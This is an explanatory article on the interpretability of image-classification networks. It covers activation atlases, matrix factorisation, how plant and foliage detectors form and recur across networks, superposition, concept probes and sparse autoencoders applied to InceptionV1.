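| 148 | Many, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| 152 | About one per class |

The two large peaks still held 97% of the photographs at layer 142. They matched the division between animals and artefacts only loosely, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The peaks then broke up quickly, and the share of a photograph's nearest neighbours from its own class rose from 10% at layer 142 to 72% at the end of the network.

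If InceptionV1 behaves similarly, the peninsulas in mixed4c could be parts of a continuous mass instead of separate clusters. But Doimo and colleagues used the activations of whole photographs, which combine an object with everything around it. Vectors from single positions could still form distinct groups for leaves and fur. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the density of single-position vectors from mixed4c.

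### Why the atlas uses a grid instead of k-means

K-means would group the activation vectors without using the flat map. It starts with k centres in the original space, assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final centre is the average of vectors grouped in the original space, whereas the average of a grid cell may combine vectors that are close only in the projection.

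Carter and colleagues tried clustering with k-means, a variant of k-means that compares vectors by angle, and DBSCAN. They preferred the grid because its images looked better and were easier to interpret. A grid also lets a reader zoom in, since smaller cells divide the same region into finer parts. These are good reasons to use the grid for exploration, but they don't show that it groups activations more accurately. The researchers suggest that a more principled clustering method might be better.

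Clustering has worked in a narrower task. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) applied it to images that strongly activate individual units in InceptionV3, a later version of the network. For one polysemantic unit, it found two directions whose optimised images resembled the two kinds of photograph that activate the unit much more clearly than the unit's own optimised image did. Some concepts also seemed to vary continuously. The path from sharp to blurred foliage would be an example, and k-means would have to divide it into an arbitrary number of clusters.

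### Splitting a photograph into groups of units

An atlas puts each activation vector in one place, even if the vector contains responses to several things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses non-negative matrix factorisation to separate them. The program writes one photograph's activations as a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

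A ≈ U · W, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W lists the weights of the units in one group, and each column of U maps where one group is active. For example, suppose three units respond to leaf texture, green and feathers, respectively. The leaf group is (2, 1, 0) and the bird group is (0, 1, 3).

| Position | Activations | Amount of leaf group | Amount of bird group |
|---|---|---|---|
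| Bright leaves | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Dim leaves | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Green bird | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Bird behind leaves | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The last position contains both groups, and the green unit contributes to each. K-means would assign this position to a single cluster, and an atlas would place it at a single point, perhaps in a separate region for birds behind leaves. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that atlases lose this kind of structure, and suggest that matrix factorisation might help recover it.

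The method also makes the layer much easier to inspect. A photograph produces 196 × 528 = 103,488 activations in mixed4d. Describing them with six groups takes only 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, and a researcher can make one optimised image and one map for each group. However, the product only approximates the original activations, so a weak but important response might be missing.

Forbidding negative numbers prevents one group from cancelling another. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports from experience that this makes the groups more independent and more meaningful, though less efficient at reproducing the activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that k-means and principal component analysis solve the same kind of factorisation problem under different restrictions. K-means assigns each vector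 to one group, principal component analysis usually uses nearly all its directions for each vector, and non-negative factorisation falls in between.

Groups calculated from one photograph explain only that photograph. A leaf group from a picture of a toucan may have different weights to one from a picture of a frog, so their optimised images alone don't show that they are the same feature.

### Groups that apply to many photographs

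In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied the same factorisation to many photographs at once. They collected images that a network assigned to the same class, cut them into random crops and averaged each crop's activations over its positions. The resulting groups can also describe new images. For "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, the groups appeared to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk. Vegetation and tree trunks were separate evidence for chain saws, which people often photograph outdoors.

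CRAFT can also divide a group that is hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops in which the group is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. This might separate a vegetation group into grass, leaves and bark. In tests by Fel and colleagues, people found these smaller groups more coherent than the originals. Because the crops come from a single predicted class, a researcher would still need to check whether "vegetation" uses the same units in chain-saw photographs as in bird photographs.

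*NeurFlow* (2025) divides the images that activate each unit into visually similar sets, then groups units with similar sets and connects the groups across layers. A polysemantic unit can therefore belong to several groups.

### Can people agree on what the cells show?

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this with a vision transformer for medical images. They made atlases from microscope images of tissue, and four pathologists independently named what each cell of an atlas showed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

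For nine types of tissue, agreement was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas cells and 0.31 on images optimised for a class. The atlas cells were therefore clearer than the optimised images but less clear than the real ones. For cancers, agreement depended heavily on the categories. It reached 0.82 for broad groups in an atlas of five cancer types, but only 0.30 and 0.37 in atlases of eight and eleven. When the pathologists had to name the exact type among the eleven, agreement fell to 0.11.

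The pathologists also disagreed more about real images when the categories were finer, so the atlas did not cause all the confusion. But the researchers had inspected all 24 layers and chosen one that showed clear groups without excessive detail, so another layer might have been harder to label. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since four people could make the same mistake about an optimised image.

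A similar study of mixed4c could ask people to label its cells one at a time, without the class labels or the neighbouring images. People will probably call a blurred green patch foliage when they see it in the middle of the plant region, but might call it cloth or water if they saw it alone. Comparing people's answers with the real image patches in each cell would show how often they were right.

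d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, offers a way to measure a region without relying on its appearance. A self-organising map is a grid in which every cell has its own reference vector. Training moves these vectors towards the data and keeps neighbouring cells similar. The program assigns each activation vector to the nearest cell, then compares where a concept falls with where all the data fall:

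D = Σ p_i · log₂(p_i / q_i), summed over all cells i

Here p_i is the share of the concept's vectors in cell i, and q_i is the share of all vectors there. On a map with 64 equally full cells, D is 0 if foliage spreads evenly over all of them and 3 if it spreads evenly over only eight. D depends on grid size, and a concept with few examples can look concentrated by chance, so a fair comparison needs the same grid and the same number of examples.

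The measure doesn't depend on where the foliage appears on the map, so it would be useful for comparing networks. Carter and colleagues report that it is hard to learn anything by looking at the atlases of two slightly different networks side by side, because the maps aren't aligned.

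## How do plant detectors form, and do they recur across networks?

Training starts from random weights and gradually turns some units into detectors. The trained weights specify how each detector combines the outputs of earlier units. Comparing copies of a network saved at different stages of training shows when its units began to respond to vegetation.

### Reading the weights between units

An active unit in one layer raises the value of a unit in the next if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights from one earlier unit to a later one form a small map, with one weight for each position in the later unit's filter window. If the weights from a unit that detects horizontal edges are positive at the top of the window and negative at the bottom, the later unit responds to horizontal edges above the window's centre.

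To trace how a detector forms, researchers rank the earlier units by the overall size of their weights to it. They then use feature visualisations and dataset examples to work out what the highest-ranked units detect, and study where in the window each unit's weights are positive or negative.

One published example is a unit in mixed3a that responds to small circles. Its strongest inputs come from curve units and a cruder circle unit in the previous layer. Another mixed3a unit responds to the absence of colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour units, so any strong colour suppresses it. In mixed3b, some units respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head. They combine simpler fur units from mixed3a, arranged so that the strands converge.

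The weights in some of InceptionV1's branches can be read less exactly. These branches contain a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a rectifier, then a 5×5 convolution. Researchers multiply the weights of the two convolutions together as if the rectifier were not there.

A large weight has no effect on the later unit's response to a photograph if the earlier unit is inactive. Multiplying each weight by the earlier unit's activation gives the exact amount that connection contributes to the later unit's value before the rectifier. For unit 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector, this calculation revealed faint curves in photographs that a researcher had labelled as having none. The researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the unit's value 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

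### What a foliage unit might combine

Nobody appears to have published a trace of this kind for a foliage unit. The most detailed catalogue of InceptionV1's early units covers 1,056 of them and stops at mixed3b, before the tree unit in mixed4b and the palm-tree unit in mixed4c. It lists plausible components, such as units for particular colours, for fine and coarse textures, and for boundaries between fine detail and a smooth surface. The unit for trees in front of sky might combine green and fine texture in part of its window with smooth blue above. Reading the weights would test this guess.

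The weights could also show whether a unit needs several ingredients at once. Suppose a foliage unit computes

a = max(0, g + t − k − 1)

where g, t and k are the activations of units for green, fine texture and knitting, each from 0 to 1. Leaves with g = 1, t = 1 and k = 0 activate the unit to 1. Smooth green cloth gives 0 because it lacks texture, and a green jumper gives 0 because the knitting unit cancels the texture. A brown beech hedge also gives 0, so the unit would miss it.

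A foliage unit could instead add up inputs from separate units for ferns, pine needles and broad leaves, any one of which would be enough to activate it. Some early edge units similarly combine inputs from units for edges that are dark on the left and units for edges that are dark on the right, so they respond to either.

A trace is only as reliable as the descriptions of the earlier units. Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 in mixed3b is "cat", but the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left. Anyone who relied on the label would conclude that a later unit took input from a whole-cat detector.

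### Do these networks rely on texture?

A foliage unit built from colour and fine texture would fit a widely held view, that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects more by texture than by shape. The main evidence comes from a test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each image combines the outline of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

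shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images for which the network chose the outline's class, and N_texture is the number for which it chose the texture's class. The score leaves out every other answer. A network that chose the outline's class 100 times, the texture's class 300 times and something else 600 times would have a shape bias of 0.25, although most of its answers matched neither.

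*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows that some of the images also keep parts of the second object's shape in what should be pure texture. An answer counted as texture may therefore depend on shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour in images and comparing how much people and networks depended on each. They found that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of small parts rather than of the whole object. Newer training methods and designs, including vision transformers, reduce this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

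The older description is still in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that traditional convolutional networks favour texture on the 2018 test and that people strongly favour shape, with large differences between kinds of object. Older networks do choose the texture's class more often than people do, but this may be because small shapes remain in the texture. The evidence now better supports the view that these networks rely on small-scale patterns than the view that they rely on texture as such.

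Local shape and texture are hard to separate in foliage, because a fern's texture consists of the outlines of its leaflets. All these tests also measure a network's final output, so they don't show what an individual foliage unit responds to.

### Grass labels after 1,108 steps

In MIT CSAIL's table for AlexNet's conv4 layer after 1,108 steps of training on Places, 166 of the 384 units pass the IoU cut-off, but they cover only 20 concepts. Forty-two of the units are labelled "grass", 37 "banded", 20 "sky", 14 "chequered" and 13 "sea".

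At this point the network had processed only about 284,000 images, at 256 per step, or a little over a tenth of the training set. The best grass unit already had an IoU of 0.14, slightly higher than the 0.13 of the best grass unit in conv5 at the end of training.

The 42 "grass" units probably respond to green or to fine, even texture, since it seems unlikely that the network had already learned 42 ways to detect grass. Grass would then be the labelled concept that best fits their response. It often fills large, fairly uniform areas, which even a crude unit can outline well. Network Dissection's bias towards rarer concepts would also favour "grass" over "green".

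The unit numbers support this explanation. All 42 grass units have numbers from 6 to 188, while all 20 sky units have numbers from 214 to 357. In the standard AlexNet design, the first 192 units of conv4 take input from one half of conv3 and the other 192 from the other half. The grass units may therefore be slightly different mixtures of the same few early signals. This too is inference, and testing it would require measuring how strongly the 42 units' activations correlate.

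Vegetation labels can also arise without training having shaped a unit to detect vegetation. In MIT CSAIL's results, three random combinations of conv4 units still qualified as tree detectors and one as a grass detector. An early grass label is therefore best treated as a sign that a unit's response correlates with grass. Testing the units on green cloth and dry, yellow grass would show how much of that correlation comes from colour.

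### From grass and mountains to trees and plants

The number of conv5 units that pass changes little during later training, but their labels become much more varied. At step 12,164, MIT CSAIL lists 88 passing units that cover 29 concepts. At the last listed step, 99 units cover 61 concepts. The number with vegetation labels only goes from 15 to 14, but grass units fall from ten to five and tree units rise from three to six.

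| Conv5 unit | Label and IoU at step 12,164 | Label and IoU at the last listed step |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Plant, 0.07 | Plant, 0.06 |
| 114 | Tree, 0.06 | Plant, 0.09 |
| 43 | Flower, 0.05 | Flower, 0.06 |
| 16 | Grass, 0.10 | Grass, 0.13 |
| 2 | Grass, 0.05 | Tree, 0.06 |
| 95 | Tree, 0.03 (fails) | Tree, 0.05 |
| 123 | Mountain, 0.09 | Tree, 0.04 |
| 249 | Snowy mountain, 0.07 | Tree, 0.05 |

Unit 35 is labelled "plant" in every conv5 table. Unit 114 had that label by step 1,200,818. Unit 123 was still labelled "mountain" in MIT CSAIL's table for an intermediate step.

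A unit's label can change without a large change in the unit. If unit 114's scores for "tree" and "plant" were close, a small shift could have reversed their order. The rise in its score from 0.06 to 0.09 is also hard to interpret, because the two concepts may have different maximum scores.

Vegetation labels seem more stable in conv3. All four units that qualify as tree detectors at step 27,396 still qualify at step 300,818, along with three new ones. Only three of the seven grass units at the earlier step keep their label.

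Zhou and colleagues report that object and part detectors begin to appear in conv5 at about step 10,000. They found no evidence that units generally pass through a texture stage before becoming object detectors. The tables are mostly consistent with this. Of the 24 conv5 units that pass with a texture label at step 12,164, 10 still pass with a texture label at the last listed step, 11 no longer pass, and 3 pass with other kinds of label. Unit 179 goes from "lined" to "crosswalk", unit 6 from "grid" to "book" and unit 208 from "waffled" to "food". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines, so unit 179 may have responded to much the same pattern throughout.

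Bau and colleagues describe units moving from visually simple concepts to complex ones, such as from "road" to "car". Unit 108, for example, is labelled "road" at step 12,164 and "airplane" later. Network Dissection counts a road as an object, so this fits the finding that units don't usually begin as texture detectors.

Units can also change when a trained network learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their concepts. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to detect waterfalls. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, describes a unit for green that became a detector for baseball fields. Training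 apparently adapts patterns that a unit already detects, so some plant detectors may begin as units for green or leafy texture.

### Does the network's design or its training set matter more?

AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 all have plant units when trained on Places. A GoogLeNet unit has the highest published score, but this doesn't show which network detects plants best, because Bau and colleagues selected only two units from each of the three deeper networks.

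Counts of whole layers are more informative. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the units in the last convolutional layer that pass as object detectors:

| Network | Training set | Object detectors | Share of the layer | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 19% | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 42% | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 38% | 84 |

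Training on scenes gave AlexNet and ResNet-152 a wider variety of object detectors than training on ImageNet did, but it increased the total number only in AlexNet. In ResNet-152, training on ImageNet produced more detectors for fewer kinds of object. Dog detectors were the most common in the networks trained on ImageNet, probably because so many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

The most common label also varies between networks trained on scenes. It was "water" for the AlexNet in this comparison, "airplane" for ResNet-152, and "tree" for the AlexNet that MIT CSAIL followed through training.

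The larger totals for ResNet-152 partly reflect its width, as it has 2,048 units in the layer, compared with 256 in AlexNet. To test the effect of width, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in conv5 to 768. The new network had about the same accuracy but detected many more concepts. Increasing the width further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new ones. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or the task may not require them.

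Other training choices also affect which detectors form. When Zhou and colleagues left out dropout, AlexNet developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of labelled concepts detected, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Plant detectors without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 of these networks, nearly all of which were versions of AlexNet, and found many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

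Vegetation detectors are rare in these networks. According to MIT CSAIL, a network trained to predict the sounds that accompany video frames has two tree units and one grass unit above the cut-off, but no plant unit. One that learned from the camera's movement has two grass units and no tree or plant units. In another motion-trained network, sky is the only object with a unit above the cut-off. The colouring network has a tree unit just below the cut-off, at 0.039. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, includes this unit among its examples.

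A network can thus develop units for trees and grass without labels, but these tasks hardly required it to distinguish plants from other textured things. All 12 networks date from about 2015 to 2017, so these results may not hold for newer self-supervised networks such as DINOv2. Training on written descriptions seems to work better, as a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to caption photographs developed many object detectors.

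### Matching units between networks

The "plant" units in two networks can be different detectors. One might respond to potted plants and the other to hedges. Zhou and colleagues report that units with the same label vary in what they respond to, both within and between networks.

Unit numbers don't correspond between separately trained networks, so researchers give both networks the same images and calculate the correlation between the activations of every unit in one and every unit in the other. They then need a rule for choosing matches. Suppose each network has two units, with these correlations:

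| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If each unit in network A is matched to the unit in network B it correlates with most, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and the average correlation is 0.85. One-to-one matching uses each unit only once. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.8. Pairing A1 with B1 instead would leave A2 with B2 and lower the average to 0.55.

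In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained convolutional networks using one-to-one matching and spectral clustering, which can match a group of units in one network with a group in another. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes this as apparently the first direct test of whether such networks learn the same representations. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), the networks shared some individual features but also had groups of units that covered the same information in different ways. For example, one network might have separate units for leaves and fur, while another had two units that each responded to both in different proportions.

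### Do networks converge on the same features?

Researchers who examined several vision networks in detail found curve detectors in all of them, and edge and colour-contrast units are common in first layers. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places three more times from different random starting weights. The resulting networks had similar accuracy and similar numbers of detectors, but this doesn't show that the detectors themselves were the same.

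*Complete or Sparse* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares four networks, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, one of them a DINOv2 model. Each unit i in one network gets the score

M(i) = max |corr(a_i, b_j)|, over all units j in the other network

where a_i and b_j are the units' activations on the same images. Units with a higher Machine Interpretability Score tended to have a higher M. This held for all 12 comparisons, counting each pair of networks in both directions. The same pattern was weaker in language models.

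Easily understood units tend to have closer counterparts, but the result doesn't establish that most units have a close one. Several units can also share the same best match. Simple visual properties might account for part of the pattern. For example, a unit that responds to green would be easy to understand and match even if neither network had learned anything specific about plants.

Untrained networks can help separate learning from such properties. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares features across 162 trained vision models, and also tests untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise. The untrained networks shared some structure with one another because they processed the same images, but this structure differed strongly from what the trained networks had in common. The similarity between trained networks is therefore at least partly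 learned. The study compares dimensions extracted from the similarities between images in each model, so it doesn't establish that the models' individual units match.

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) points out that standard measures of similarity don't change if one rotates the space of activations. Rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of units but preserves the distances between images, so two layers can receive a perfect score even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

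If two vision networks are compared using sparse autoencoders, a feature without a match does not necessarily count against convergence, since one autoencoder might have missed it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two autoencoders that learned from the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Under one-to-one matching, they shared only 42% of their features. Both autoencoders analysed the same language model, so the disagreement came from the method for extracting features, not from differences between networks.

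Convergence may also depend on the task. *Contravariance Theory* argues that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on them compute in more similar ways. It cites experiments on recurrent networks, which process sequences, where harder tasks made the networks' computations more alike even though their weights differed more. A task that requires separating fields, forests and gardens might similarly make plant detectors more likely to form, whatever the network's design.

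The evidence for convergence is good for simple early features and for some of what whole layers represent. It is much weaker for plant detectors, because it consists mainly of units in different networks being given the same label. No published study appears to have matched foliage units between networks. A researcher could start by measuring the correlation between the two highest-scoring plant units, unit 56 in GoogLeNet's inception_4e and unit 264 in ResNet-152's res5c, on photographs of different plants. Adding images of green cloth and autumn leaves, and repeating the test on an untrained copy of each network, would show whether the units share more than a response to green texture.

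## Is a concept held by one unit or by a combination?

Looking for the same foliage unit in two networks assumes that single units are the right things to compare. Some researchers call a layer's units a privileged basis, meaning that training tends to align concepts with single units. Others see a unit as one direction among many in the space of activation vectors, and expect a random weighted combination of units to match a concept as often as a single unit does.

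In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported no difference in interpretability between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. If that were right, the label "plant" on unit 114 of AlexNet's conv5 would reveal little about how the network organises images, because random combinations of units would get similar labels.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position, this layer produces a vector a of 256 activations. The researchers multiplied it by a random rotation matrix Q:

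r = Q · a

Each number in r is a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all 256 units. Multiplying r by the transposed matrix Qᵀ recovers a exactly, so a network with that extra step would produce the same outputs as the original. The rotated layer is therefore just as useful for classifying scenes.

Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts when it treated the 256 combinations as units. When the researchers rotated the layer only part of the way, the drop was smaller, and it grew as they rotated further.

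This may be because each combination gives any single unit only a small weight. The squared weights in each combination add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 or −1/16. If a tree activates one unit to 16 and leaves the others at zero, the combinations have values of around 1 or −1, and none of them stands out as a tree detector.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all directions are equally meaningful. The rectifier may be part of the reason, because it acts on each unit separately and so treats the units' axes differently from other directions. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues that whether units form a privileged basis depends on the network's architecture.

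However, the experiment compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't rule out another set of directions that matches concepts better than the units do. The count also includes only concepts in the Broden dataset, and it doesn't show that each concept has one unit or that each unit has one concept. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often matches a combination of several units.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

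Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting a subtle visual property they share, because its optimised images contain cats' eyes and whiskers and the shiny fronts of cars rather than something common to both. They also followed a fairly pure car detector in mixed4c into the next layer, where the network spreads its signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

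Some concepts seem to need several units at once. Bozoukov found many meaningful directions for animal parts in mixed4d. Units from the 5×5 branch typically accounted for about 40% to 60% of such a direction and units from other branches made up the rest, so no single unit would capture it well.

David Bau, who led the rotation experiment, takes a middle position. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), he observes that some units seem to encode specific concepts but many have no clear one.

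A combination of units can represent a concept in two ways, which an Anthropic essay calls composition and superposition. In composition, each unit keeps its own meaning. For example, a unit for green and a unit for fine texture could together represent foliage. In superposition, the network stores unrelated features in overlapping sets of units, so a unit may not have a single meaning.

### Storing six features in four units

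Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has units. For example, a layer with four units could store six features by using a different pair of units for each.

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A responds to leaves, cats and cars, so it looks as puzzling as unit 55. But a later unit can still detect leaves by combining A with a second unit, B, using max(0, A + B − 1). A leaf activates both units, so the result is 1. The result is 0 for a cat, which activates only one of them, and for brick, which activates neither.

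The scheme fails when features occur together. A leaf against brick, a cat beside water and a car beside bread each set all four units to 1, so the later layers can't distinguish these scenes. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear in the same place.

Larger layers have room for many more features. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but an enormous number that are nearly so. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in absolute value, so reading one feature picks up little of another.

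Polysemantic units don't prove that a layer uses superposition. A layer with exactly as many features as units could also mix several features in each unit, as the rotated AlexNet layer does. That mixing could be undone without loss, whereas superposition always risks some confusion between features.

### Dividing one unit into several

One remedy starts from a polysemantic unit and looks for its separate meanings among the photographs that activate it:

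1. Collect the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Record the whole layer's activation vector for each photograph.
3. Group similar vectors with a clustering algorithm.
4. Average each group and use the average as a new direction.

Suppose cats produce the values (5, 4, 0) in unit 55, an ear unit and a headlamp unit, while cars produce (5, 0, 4). Unit 55 responds equally to both. Projecting onto the direction (5, 4, 0), scaled to length 1, gives about 6.4 for cats and 3.9 for cars, so the other units help to separate them. This is how the InceptionV3 experiment found two directions for one polysemantic unit.

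Another approach groups the photographs by which earlier units caused the response. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses these groups to replace a unit with several subunits. For each strong response, the program lists how much each earlier unit contributed, which is the connection's weight times the earlier unit's activation. It scales each list to length 1, so that only the pattern matters, and groups similar lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that also determines the number of groups. Each group gets a subunit. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to some groups than to the others, only those groups' subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share the weight equally.

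Here is how this could divide a unit that responds to both leaves and cars:

| Earlier unit | Original weight | Leaf subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf texture | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Headlamp | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bright edges | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a fern activates the earlier units to 2, 0 and 1, the original unit has a value of 5, and the subunits have values of 4.5 and 0.5. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so adding their values gives the original unit's value on any image, and the network's answers don't change.

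The published method works on fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. In mixed4b it would apply directly to the 160 units of the 1×1 branch, but not to the 224 units of the 3×3 branch. It also treats each unit separately, so several units could each produce a leaf subunit.

### Learning a direction from labelled examples

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a simple classifier can find a direction for it. Kim and colleagues introduced such directions in 2018 as concept activation vectors. To find one for grass, the researcher runs photographs with and without grass through the network and records one layer's activations. A linear classifier, or probe, then learns a vector v and a constant b for which

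v · a + b

is positive when grass is present and negative when it isn't. The vector v is the concept activation vector.

High accuracy doesn't show that the vector represents grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object in a layer of ResNet-50, each using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. Every probe separated its training photographs perfectly, which was easy because the layer has far more dimensions than there were photographs. On new photographs, average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

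The researchers then trained a second probe for each object to recognise photographs that the original probe had wrongly accepted, without showing it any examples of the object itself. Its average accuracy on the real object was 74%. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets.

Much of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from things that accompany its concept. A grass probe might learn open fields, daylight and cows. Some mistakes may also closely resemble the object, so background may not explain all of the 74%. A researcher who trains probes for "leaf", "grass" and "tree" will probably get three fairly accurate directions even if the network doesn't distinguish between them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes generally matched their concepts better when they took the object's position in the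 image into account.

There is a further complication. The best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions. Suppose leaves raise only the first of two units, while bright light raises both equally:

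a = leaf · (1, 0) + light · (1, 1)

The direction (1, −1) responds to leaves but not to light, because the light's two contributions cancel. But adding leaves to an image moves the activations along (1, 0), the encoding direction. Moving the activations along (1, −1) to test how the network uses leaves would also lower the second unit's activation, which leaves don't affect. To test how a concept affects later layers, a researcher should change the activations along the encoding direction.

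### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions for a whole layer at once, without labels. It rewrites each activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

f = max(0, E · (a − b) + e)

â = b + Σ f_i · d_i, summed over all features i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights E and the constants b and e to minimise

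‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The other term penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying f_i by the length of d_i ensures that training can't reduce the penalty just by making the feature strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The four-unit example shows how this can undo superposition. A leaf produces (1, 1, 0, 0). Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features for units A and B, but √2, or about 1.41, with a single feature in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). The penalty therefore favours a leaf feature over two features for polysemantic units.

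The same penalty can also create spurious features. A leaf against brick produces (1, 1, 1, 1). The penalty is about 2.83 if the autoencoder represents this as a leaf plus a brick, but only 2 if it uses a single feature for leafy brick walls, with the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). If leafy walls are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, the autoencoder may learn this one even though the layer stores leaves and brick separately.

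Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. Researchers then tried the technique on vision networks, including InceptionV1.

### What autoencoders found in InceptionV1

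In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers, up to mixed3b. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units, and was trained on 5 billion activation vectors. InceptionV1's known curve units cover only some orientations, and several of the autoencoder features responded to curves at the missing orientations.

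Some features also divided polysemantic units. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the feature for both became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the view that the unit mixes two features, but it also shows that how the autoencoder divides the unit depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

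Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, divided into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A foliage unit might similarly divide into a general fine-texture feature and a leaf feature. Gorton gives these as examples and doesn't estimate how many units divide so neatly.

Bozoukov extended the work to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using TopK autoencoders with 32 active features. Each dictionary had 16 times as many features as its layer had units, or 8,192 features for the 512 units of mixed4b. The reported features include colours, animals facing left or right, parts of animals and particular kinds of dog. In one case, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b fed a more general animal feature in mixed4c.

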